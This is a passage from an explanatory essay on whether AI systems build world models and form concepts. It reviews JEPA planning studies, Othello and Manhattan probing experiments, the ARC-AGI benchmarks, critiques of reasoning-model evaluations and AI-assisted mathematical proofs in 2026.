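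*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested how far ahead world models could plan in simulated manipulation tasks. The models were built on five video and image encoders, including two from the V-JEPA 2 family. When they predicted five steps ahead, they ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not help.

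They then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model's success rate at twenty steps was 40%, so better prediction would have barely helped. The problem was that the planner gave higher scores to actions that brought the arm closer to the goal, but many tasks require moving away first, for instance to get the gripper behind an object.

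For distant goals, planning once without checking new observations succeeded in 23% of attempts. Replanning from new observations raised this to 30%, predicting all the way to the goal to 47%, and supplying nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration to 76%. A world model can apparently do a lot once someone divides the task into subgoals. Learning hierarchical plans, which LeCun (2023) listed among the field's open challenges, appears from these results to remain unsolved.

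The same study points to a more modest use. When the world model chose among eight actions proposed by a conventional robot-control network, the success rate rose from 65% to 77%. If JEPA ends up as a component inside other systems, both sides will be able to say they were right.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far added little public evidence for JEPA. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and in early June had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September the company's vice-president for world models said it was in a "research and building phase". Having little to show is normal for a company less than a year old, and is weak evidence in either direction. For now the case for JEPA rests on work from Meta and universities, nearly all of it on short physical tasks. JEPA systems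 have not shown the broad competence that would make them rivals to LLMs as a route to AGI.

### The argument from accumulating error

LeCun has an older argument, which he presented widely in 2023, that has nothing to do with physics. An LLM writes one token at a time, and any token may take the answer off course. Suppose each step fails with independent probability e and no failure can be undone. The chance of getting through n steps is then

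P = (1 − e)^n

A system with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If this described LLMs, their long chains of reasoning would almost always contain an error.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are not. Suppose the system checks each step, catches nine out of ten errors and redoes those steps. The rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The chance still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and at 1,000 steps it is back to about 37%. Checking every step this way therefore lets the system complete tasks roughly ten times as long with the same chance of success.

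Checking the finished result can raise the success rate much more. If one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a reliable test identifies the successes, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time. Software tests and proof checkers can identify successes in programming and mathematics. Agents now complete many-hour software tasks that involve far more than 100 steps, which would be practically impossible if one step in a hundred caused the whole task to fail.

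Errors can also fail to be independent in the other direction, because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may keep the system from noticing it, and then repeated attempts go wrong in the same way. Some mistakes, such as sending an email or dropping a glass, are irreversible. LeCun's formula is therefore still a fair warning about work in which errors are hard to see or undo, but it does not show that producing output one token at a time is the problem.

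JEPA has the same weakness. When it predicts several steps ahead, each prediction becomes the input to the next, and the errors build up. Maes and colleagues deal with this by having the system carry out only the first few planned actions before it observes its surroundings again. Outside feedback also helps language models, as when a coding agent runs its program and reads the error message.

### Othello: a board that nobody showed the network

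The cleanest experiments on whether next-token prediction can produce a world model use tiny worlds whose true state the researchers know.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 playable squares. The data did not describe the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

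The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Even if a probe can read the board from the network's internal activity, the network might not use it. To test this, the researchers altered the activity until the probe showed a different colour on one square, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to suit the altered position, as expected if it used the board. Measured against the legal moves in that position, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. For positions that no legal game can reach and that could not have appeared in the network's training data, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

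Critics could object that the probe was complex enough to work out the board by itself, since simpler linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answered this objection by showing that the network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black and white. A linear probe works when it uses these categories, and simple vector addition is enough to change the network's representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board representations in seven different language models, so the result is not limited to one network.

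### Manhattan: good directions and a strange map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan as the world to be learned, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They trained networks on routes written as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. One network was trained only on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

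The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. In their example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, a program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full. A stricter test uses two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Since the taxi is in the same place either way, the network should accept the same continuations after both routes. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on this test and the one trained on shortest routes scored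 0.10, while a network with a true map would score 1.

The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk network. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to a correct map at the same rate, the result looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

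This matters when trips include detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of trips validly when 75% of turns were random.

For two years this was a standard citation for the view that such networks only appear to have world models. In September 2026 Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read almost every intersection from its activity, and for 99.4% of intersections the internal representation implied exactly the right set of legal turns. When they moved the taxi's encoded position next to the destination, the network gave the right turn from the new position. They also found a "compass", a signal for the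 direction of the destination. Without it the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures behind the strange map to errors in how the network tracks its position. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. Normally the signal for the true position is still the strongest. But the trips in the map test were much longer than those in training, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination instead of 9. Late in such a trip and far from the goal, the correct signal weakens, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. Removing the interference restored much of the network's performance.

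Most errors were harmless, because overlapping intersections tend to have the same legal turns, and the network could recover its position from its record of earlier intersections. So a plain next-token predictor corrected its own errors, which LeCun's formula rules out. The network still made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long trips.

Both studies imply that this network shouldn't be trusted to navigate far from its training data, but they point to different remedies. A network without a map might need a new architecture, while more varied training or a larger network might be enough to fix one that has a map but loses its place on unfamiliar trips. However, Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the random-walk network, which was already the best of the three, so it doesn't show that the network that failed after a few detours has a map.

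### Planets: the right orbits and the wrong law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained the network on simulated orbits until it predicted future positions very accurately. Then they trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets, and looked for the formula that best described its force predictions. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, that small amount of data should have been enough for it to arrive at Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of distance. Instead, the formulas were wrong and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

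The paper calls this a test of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a system relies on when it generalises from little data. The network's assumptions suited orbits but not the physics that produces them. Similarly, in the early seventeenth century Kepler could describe how planets move, decades before Newton explained why, but his ellipses could not be used to predict tides or the paths of cannonballs.

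One can object that nothing in the original training required a force law. If a network only has to predict positions, it is sensible for it to learn a good geometrical rule. This is a fair defence of the network, but it also supports the sceptics' point that accurate prediction in one setting may not bring understanding that carries over to another.

### Three meanings of "has a world model"

Both camps cite this literature because they mean different things by "world model". *Beyond World Models* (2025) gives two typical statements. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, considers Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". LeCun uses the term for the internal models that people and animals use to learn how the world works, and says current machine learning lacks them.

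In the weakest sense, a language model has learned a model of the world if someone can decode the state of the world from the network's activity. In a stronger sense, the network must also use that information to produce its output. In the strongest sense, the representation must also keep working in situations unlike those in training. The table applies these three definitions to the networks that have comparable results.

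| Network and training data | Can a probe decode the state? | Does the network use it? | Does it still work in unfamiliar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random legal games | Yes (1.7% error) | Yes | Yes, even after forced moves |
| Othello, championship games | Mostly (9.4% error) | Not established | No, fails as soon as moves are forced |
| Manhattan, random walks | Yes (1% error) | Yes | Partly (74% of trips valid with three turns in four random) |
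| Manhattan, shortest routes | Mostly (9% error) | Not established | No (8% valid with one turn in ten random) |

The orbit experiment tests only the last column, and its result is negative. Ng's statement is well supported in the first two senses, at least for small networks. Next-token prediction can produce more than surface statistics, contrary to what some sceptics say, but sceptics are right that what it produces often fails on cases unlike the training data.

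Success on a task does not show that a network has a world model either. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses perfectly, yet nobody would say that it contained a model of the game. They also require that the state not be readable directly from the input, since otherwise the network would not have had to infer it. Their criteria deliberately leave out the effects of actions, which are central to what LeCun means by a world model. Beckmann and colleagues tested those effects by inserting an intersection and a turn into the network. For 77% of streets, the representation that grew most was that of the correct next intersection. The network was trained only to continue sequences, but it could predict the consequence of an action, though far from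 perfectly.

The table also shows that the networks trained on random games and random walks generalised far better than those trained on expert play and efficient routes. Expert games cover fewer situations, and a taxi that always takes the shortest route never has to find its way back from a wrong turn. Much of the text that LLMs learn from similarly leaves out the author's mistakes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, is closer to a random walk. This analogy extrapolates from very small worlds, but if it holds, the criticism applies much more strongly to the narrow reading of current methods, which is scaling up LLMs, than to the toolkit reading, which includes reinforcement learning.

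Evidence on full-sized LLMs is thinner, because nobody can write down the true state of the world their training text describes. Vafa and colleagues tested GPT-4 on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues for each, and it scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated equivalent situations alike. The result shows that an LLM can answer correctly with an incoherent world model, but it is weak evidence of how common this is now, because GPT-4 is several generations old and had no reasoning training.

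### Robots and self-driving cars

If LeCun is right that models trained mainly on text and other recorded data cannot handle the physical world, they should be poor at controlling robots. Until recently, the evidence fit this prediction, as the leading robot systems were specialised networks trained on demonstrations for particular machines and tasks.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, connected to robots in 12 settings, most of them simulated. The tests covered robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids, household chores and navigation. The model's weights stayed fixed, but before each test it studied the demonstrations that specialised systems would have trained on, and wrote itself notes and small programs. With the normal limit on steps, it matched or beat the best published result in most settings.

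Allowing the model up to ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, to 81.9%. The model detected failed grasps, changed its approach and tried again, which contradicts the assumption that every error is final.

Results on real robots were more mixed. Across eight robots, the model was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. A physical robot can't always keep retrying, because it may break something. The model was also expensive, and slow enough that the scene could change before it chose an action. Without demonstrations it struggled with unfamiliar mechanisms, and in long household tasks it could lose track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. The researchers conclude that the model is largely competent but not yet useful in practice.

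This is strong evidence against the view that a system built around an LLM cannot act in the physical world at all, but weaker evidence against LeCun's premise about text, because GPT-6 Astra can process images, had demonstrations to study, and in some set-ups left the fast movements to a specialised controller. The trouble with unfamiliar mechanisms is also roughly what he would predict. JEPA has no comparable record across so many machines, so a sceptic can't cite it as a system that already does better.

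Self-driving cars are limited evidence in this dispute. In 2022 LeCun wrote that the best systems were "very far from matching human reliability in real-world tasks such as driving". By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its published data showed fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same areas. LeCun's statement about reliability therefore no longer holds where those cars operate. But they are specialised machines that rely on detailed maps, laser sensors and data from millions of miles of driving. LeCun's usual comparison is with a teenager who learns to drive in about twenty hours, and Waymo has not shown that a machine can learn that quickly. Its success also doesn't vindicate LLMs, because Waymo did not achieve it by scaling up a chatbot.

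### Does any of this matter for desk work?

Slow, clumsy robots are an obstacle to HLMI and FAOL, the survey milestones that include manual jobs. They matter much less for the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which a system could meet without being able to fold laundry.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that mathematics, formal logic and algorithmic problems have explicit rules and do not depend on learning through the senses. It adds that systems can learn much structure from language even in fields that seem to need a world model. The gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad fit this view. Proponents who expect automated research to come first can therefore accept LeCun's premise about tilted cups without weakening their case much.

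Some desk work, unlike mathematics, requires knowledge of physical things. An engineer reviewing a bridge design and a doctor reading a patient's notes both rely on it, and it is unclear how much of it a system can learn from text and images. Other desk jobs don't involve physics but still require predicting the consequences of actions. A lawyer has to anticipate how the other side will respond to a filing, and a programmer has to know what a change will break elsewhere. A system that gets these predictions wrong fails at the job, even if it writes well.

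The most relevant failures are therefore those that do not depend on having a body. A robot can lose track of its own effects on the world, such as having left the refrigerator open. An agent that loses track of which files it changed has the same problem, as does a taxi-navigation network that loses its place on a long trip. LeCun's argument will apply to AGI under every definition if such failures persist in long office tasks, but it will mostly be about robots if they become rarer as models improve.

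## Whether AI systems form concepts or match patterns

A neural network that has accurately learned one city or one board game may have learned nothing it can use elsewhere. People carry general ideas from one situation to the next. For example, a child who understands "inside" can apply it to boxes, rooms and drawings after seeing a few examples of each. Researchers call this concept formation. Many sceptics think neural networks do little of it and instead learn surface regularities, which are patterns that hold in the training data but fail when the situation changes.

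### What Marcus, Mitchell and Chollet claim

Gary Marcus's version of the claim is about rules that apply to any input. In the late 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave them odd numbers, which end in 1, they still put a 0 in the last place. They had learned what usually appears in each position rather than the rule that output equals input. Modern LLMs copy odd numbers easily, but Marcus has kept the broader argument. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as the view that robust AI must combine learned representations with compositional structure, in which parts recombine according to rules, and that learning from data alone struggles to achieve this.

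Melanie Mitchell's concern is that a right answer is poor evidence of a concept if a shortcut would have given the same answer.

François Chollet's claim is about efficiency, and it has changed. He and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, hold that an LLM without reasoning steps can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits reasoning systems with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with new problems, but says this ability is limited to fields where the model already has broad knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. It argues that human reasoning has no such limits.

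### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet turns his definition of intelligence, efficiency in acquiring new skills, into a formula. Without its weighting terms, it is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

D is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system's preparation covers. P is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E is the relevant experience it gets. If one player masters a new game in 20 minutes and another needs ten million practice matches to reach the same level, they have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

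High scores alone don't refute the sceptics, because developers can make a system skilled at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. A chess program's rating is therefore almost no guide to how well it would learn a different game.

The definition is hard to apply, though. Chollet measures D, P and E in algorithmic information, which depends on the length of the shortest program that would produce a given result, and no general method can compute that length. Nobody outside the laboratory that trained an LLM knows how much relevant experience it has had. A sceptic can always say that E must have been large, and because no score can disprove that, the claim isn't worth much. It becomes testable only when someone can show that the system had little relevant experience.

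*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet doesn't claim to measure intelligence in any absolute sense. He compares it with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well too, but no amount of fitness prepares a human body for the surface of Venus. Like LeCun, he regards human intelligence as specialised, but he uses human tasks as the yardstick because they are the only range of tasks that people know how to assess.

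### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind. In the first pair, the input is a hollow blue square containing a single red cell, and in the output the square's whole interior is red. The second pair has two hollow rectangles, one above the other, with a green cell in one and a yellow cell in the other. In the output, each is filled with the colour of its cell. In the third pair, the rectangle has a gap in its top wall, and its interior is empty in the output. The test grid contains a closed, hollow U with a red cell inside, and a square with a gap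 in its bottom wall and a green cell inside.

Most people would see containers, one of which leaks. They would fill the U with red, leave the space between its arms alone, and leave the leaking square empty. But another rule also fits all three examples: colour every cell that has blue somewhere to its left and right, unless the top wall is broken. On the test grid, this rule colours the space between the arms of the U and fills the leaking square, so the test grid can distinguish this shortcut from the concept of a container.

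ARC puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist, that they move as wholes, and that some pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or other learned symbols. Chollet can't calculate prior knowledge (P) or experience (E), so he designed the puzzles this way to keep both low and similar for everyone.

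### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for five years. In the first competition, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Scaling up LLMs helped little. In 2024 teams reached 53.5% by training a network further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. That December OpenAI's reasoning system o3 scored about 88%, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.2 did slightly better a year later for about $12 per puzzle, and that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

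ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the first version's grids but required several steps of reasoning, with rules that interact and symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, up from 30. Leading models scored under 5% at launch. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next competition in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%.

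The competition entries are cheap to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with an openly available model, four modest graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. Running the whole test on that hardware costs tens of dollars at ordinary rental prices.

But some of the progress on these two versions may come from training on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate millions of ARC-like puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this has happened, intentionally or not. In one of its tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or give the colour code.

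ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and a few available actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. For each level that a system completes, the score is

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in a typical successful first attempt by a person and a is the number the system took. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, matching people on the opening tutorial level and then failing would earn 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so the models were failing almost everywhere, including on the tutorials.

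The average person can't solve every game, despite the human score of 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed it. The baseline h comes only from people who finished the level. If four or five people finished, for example, h is the number of actions that the third best of them took.

Scores had risen sharply six months after launch. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. With a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%.

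| Version | Task | Typical time for a person | Early AI score | Best AI score given here | Cost of running the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few examples | 30 seconds | About 20% (2020) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2, 2025) | About $12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with several interacting rules | 5 minutes | Under 5% | 91.25% (Chen, 2026) | $0.20 a puzzle for the 2025 winner |
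| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Work out the rules and goal of a game | 8 minutes | 0.5% | 100% with the adapter, 81.2% without | $340 to $475 a game for GPT-6 Astra |

The last cost is GPT-6 Astra's total bill divided by the 55 games in the test set. The foundation's human players cost far less, about $20 per completed game.

The two kinds of test software give such different scores that the choice between them matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official software had made an earlier model look much worse than it was by discarding its reasoning between moves. The foundation has good reasons to compare all models under identical conditions. But the adapter score is more relevant to whether a system can form an idea of an unfamiliar game, because the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and adds no hints about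 the games.

Software written for these games can raise a model's score, but it doesn't always help. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% inside a program from researchers at Duke University, but in another it scored 0% both ways. The researchers had developed their program on a few public games, and they did some of the problem-solving themselves.

During the games, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the state of play. Frieder's system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and nobody trained its weights on the test games. This looks much more like forming a concept than matching a stored pattern. Marcus could fairly add that he said neural networks needed explicit symbols and rules. If so, his argument against current methods applies to them in the narrow sense of scaling up LLMs,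 and much less to systems that write and run programs.

### Does the test move whenever AI passes it?

Proponents of current methods complain that each success leads to a new test and another announcement that AI has fallen short. The ARC Prize Foundation is already developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

Chollet replies that he has never treated any one version as the final test of AGI. The series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls "definitionally a moving target". By his standard, an AGI can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. On this view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

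That position is consistent, and the definition has stayed much the same since 2019. But it means a low score at launch carries little information. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a new version will start near zero as long as any such tasks exist, however rare they are. How long each version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 under six months if one accepts the adapter score. This evidence suggests that the gap between people and AI is closing quickly, at least on small visual puzzles.

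The result may not generalize to other work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may define AGI so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures only aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies to successes as well as failures, since a system that learns grid games as fast as people do might still be slow to learn an unfamiliar job.

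### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's group has tried to test whether AI systems' answers come from concepts or from pattern matching. It uses ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". A system that has a concept should solve all the puzzles in that group. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, a 2023 paper by Mitchell's group, found a large gap between GPT-4 and people.

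Two years later, reasoning models had closed much of that gap. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to produce the output grid and state in plain language the rule it had used. They then judged by hand whether each rule was wrong, captured the intended concept, or fitted the examples for some unintended reason. They did the same with rules written by people.

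When the models received the grids as text, with numbers for colours, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules relied on unintended features considerably more often than people's rules did, so accuracy alone overstated the models' ability to abstract. When the models received the puzzles as images, accuracy understated that ability. It fell sharply, but many of the wrong answers came with a rule that did capture the concept, so the models had apparently identified the concept and then failed to apply it to the grid.

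The method assumes that the stated rule is the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the rules nearly always agreed with the grids the models produced, which supports this assumption but does not prove it, since a model could construct a matching rule afterwards. Calling a rule "unintended" also favours human habits, because a model given a grid of numbers may reasonably use numerical patterns that a person looking at colours would not see. The study is still good evidence that in 2025 models often gave right answers without using human-like concepts. GPT-6 Astra is more than a year newer, and its near-perfect play on hidden games would be hard to achieve with shortcuts that work only on the examples.

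### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models don't really reason comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

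Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered directly. On easy puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used less computation. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. One reasoning model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11 moves. They suspected that the model had seen many Hanoi solutions in training and few river-crossing ones.

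*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days, and its human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply points out that the models had limits on how much they could write. If each move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs some 330,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three had no solution, yet the scoring program counted the models as having failed. The reply adds that the number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty, since Hanoi is long but mechanical, while crossing a river safely requires a search through alternatives. When asked for a short program that would print all the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote a correct one.

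These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not all the failures. The models started to go wrong at around eight to ten disks, where a full solution still fits well within the limits, and they also failed an 11-move river crossing that has a solution. Writing a program that solves Hanoi doesn't prove understanding either, because it is a standard textbook exercise. The experiment mostly measured how reliably the 2025 models could carry out a long procedure without tools. Their unreliability is a real weakness, but people have it too, and few would list a thousand Hanoi moves by hand without a mistake. It is weak evidence about whether a system can form the concept that the procedure depends on.

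### New mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled questions that nobody knew the answers to, so the answers couldn't have been in their training data. These results are much stronger evidence than any puzzle score about whether AI systems form concepts or match patterns.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a well-known estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November, and the organisations behind Lean, the language in which a computer checks the proof, endorsed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem, then steered Claude towards a setting where two ideas looked as if they could be combined. Near the end, by Alpöge's account, Claude made a crucial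 suggestion. An expert therefore chose the direction, and the AI supplied at least one decisive step.

People contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables so that a list of conditions, each involving three of them, all hold. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Much better methods were known, but they all still took exponential time, and the hypothesis was that every method must. OpenAI's AI found a method that does not. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, for which a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. People contributed the question, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi posed in 1999.

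This second result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that AI only recombines what people have written. Researchers had treated the hypothesis as probably true for 25 years, and hundreds of papers had built on it. Only following the patterns in that literature would have led a system away from the answer.

Judging whether either result contains a new concept is harder than judging whether it is correct. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of code with no accompanying paper, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. That length was misleading, since a version posted five days later had only 76,000 lines. Alpöge's description of two ideas that might work together suggests that the proof combines known ideas. For 3-SAT, Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that researchers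 posted simpler proofs within days. They could hardly have done that if the AI's argument had been a mass of special cases with no idea people could grasp.

Even if both proofs turn out to combine known ideas, that wouldn't distinguish AI from most mathematicians. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem largely by connecting theories that others had built. Sceptics who demand more want AI to invent a concept that reorganises a whole field, as Évariste Galois did when he studied equations through their symmetries, but very few people have ever done that.

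Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team takes the year's results in mathematics to show that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. The team is aiming ARC-AGI-4 at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. The mathematics results fit what the foundation said in the spring, because models have broad knowledge of mathematics and a computer can check every step. The foundation also said then that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". Nobody has defined that term, so it is unclear whether the autumn's results qualify.

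The July results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol support the foundation's caution. The model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. But *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even a threefold improvement, which OpenAI got from its two settings, would have left the model far behind people at simple games. It was not as good at working out an unfamiliar situation as it was at proof. GPT-6 Astra largely closed that gap two months later, so the gap wasn't a permanent feature of the method.

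Marcus's networks failed to copy a digit in the last position when they hadn't seen it there before. That kind of pattern matching could not have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the claim that neural networks learn only surface regularities is no longer tenable for the kind of system that did. Narrower claims are easier to defend. Current systems may still need far more experience than people to acquire a new concept, and they may be much weaker where no computer can check their work.

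### Experiments that could separate the views

The claim about experience is the easier of the two to test, because researchers can control what a small model learns from. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch by its developer, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The 2025 competition winner scored lower with a model about fifty times larger. If such small models keep improving without more training puzzles, they will be getting more efficient in Chollet's sense. But if they improve only when developers train them on millions of practice puzzles, he could argue that their added skill comes from the extra practice.

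Researchers could extend Mitchell's method by changing a puzzle's appearance while keeping its concept, for example by recolouring the grids, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols, or turning the containers into hexagons. A system that relies on shortcuts should do noticeably worse on the changed puzzles, while one that has the concept should do about as well as before. In mathematics, researchers can check whether other people's proofs start to use the definitions that an AI-written proof introduces. Useful concepts tend to spread beyond the problem that prompted them, though this may take years.

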